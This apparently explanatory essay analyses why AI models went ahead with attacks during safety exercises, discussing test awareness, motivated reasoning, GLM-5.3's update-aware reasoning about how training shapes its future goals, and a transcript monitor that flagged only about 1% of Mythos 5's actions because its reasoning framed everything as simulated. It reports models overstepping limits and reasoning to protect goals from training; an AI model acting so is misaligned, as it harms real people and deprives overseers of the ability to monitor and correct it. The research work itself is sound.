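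A model may know that it is a model but be wrong about basic facts such as when it is running. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked models whether the maintainer was real, the models cited the year 2026 as a sign that their surroundings were artificial in 12% of answers. Mythos 5 was one of these models, although Anthropic had released it in June 2026. It seems to have assumed that it was still running in the period its training data came from.

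Recognising a test is a different ability, which a model can have but not use. In the 100 simulated exercises, Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs that someone might be testing its alignment. When the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it answered correctly 45% of the time.

The kind of test a model suspects also matters. Models that suspect a test of their alignment generally don't attack, while those that conclude their surroundings are fake seem more willing to, presumably because they expect no one to get hurt. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of runs that its tools' results were fabricated, and it attacked in 32% of runs. It was right about the results, so we can't tell from its attack rate how it would treat real people. A single score for "test awareness" would combine a suspicion that makes models more careful with one that may make them less careful.

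A model's ability to predict its own behaviour is harder to assess. Anthropic asked the internal research model whether it would take its next step if it knew for certain that the target was real. It answered no 225 times out of 300, but in 210 of those cases it continued the task anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated. The model had only predicted what it would do if it were certain, and it did stop when Anthropic inserted that certainty into its reasoning. Its prediction may therefore have been accurate, and its mistake may have been to deny that the condition applied.

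*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 sometimes reasons that if it misbehaves now, training could reinforce the behaviour and make it more likely later. The model takes this into account when deciding how to act. It occasionally reasons this way without any prompting, in tests that don't mention training. Højmark and Newman, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, call this update-aware reasoning. Their best guess is that it developed from the model trying to work out what would earn reward during training.

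In their examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it inferred its developers intended. A model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to protect them from training, as Ngo, Chan and Mindermann feared. The examples also show concern for effects beyond the current task, which nobody found in the break-ins. GLM-5.3 behaved well with this longer horizon, whereas Mythos 5 did harm while pursuing only the flag. The two models took different tests, so this isn't a proper dissociation, but it suggests that neither a long horizon nor this kind of self-awareness is a good measure of danger unless the model's goals are also known.

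### Why the models went ahead

Anthropic's first explanation, in July, was that the models were misinformed. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation, and the models regularly wrote that they were in one. Being misinformed about permission explains Opus 4.7's behaviour fairly well, because it stopped when it learned that access was prohibited. But even Opus 4.7 was careless, since it hardly ever questioned whether it had permission until somebody asked. Anthropic has since withdrawn the July explanation and regrets relying on what the models said they believed.

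In September, it instead blamed biased reasoning and recklessness. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly think Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning, favouring conclusions that let it continue. They identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real, all supporting the view that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 expressed this view more often as the attack went on, although in 18 of 25 runs the new evidence suggested that the maintainer was real.

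However, one-sided mistakes don't prove a motive, because a model that starts out convinced it is in an exercise will also tend to misread evidence in that direction. Its growing confidence could come from rereading its own earlier statements. Sinha and colleagues found a similar effect, in which earlier mistakes in a conversation made models more likely to make new ones. Better evidence of a motive is Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when told they were private, compared with 13% otherwise. The model had seen the same evidence in both cases, so that evidence can't explain the difference.

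The replay study suggests a third explanation, which is that Mythos 5 could judge that the attack was wrong but didn't apply this judgement while attacking. This resembles goal neglect, but Duncan's participants knew the rule before they started, whereas the models reached their judgement only when a researcher raised the question. In the replays, models explicitly considered harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked. In many of the others, they may never have considered whether the attack was wrong.

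That can't be the whole explanation, because in the 100 simulated exercises, GPT-6 Astra considered real-world harm in 99% of the runs in which it attacked, and Mythos 5 considered it in 40% of its own such runs. The three explanations probably apply to different models and moments. For Mythos 5, recklessness combined with a gap between judgement and action fits the evidence best. It knew enough to condemn the attack when asked, so a model's knowledge of its situation does not always determine how it acts. But such knowledge changed behaviour in some cases, especially when it was explicit, recent and about what the model was allowed to do.

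The biased reasoning also makes such behaviour harder to catch. Anthropic tested a monitor, another AI model that reads transcripts and flags dangerous behaviour, on the incident in which Mythos 5 published the package. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because that model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%.
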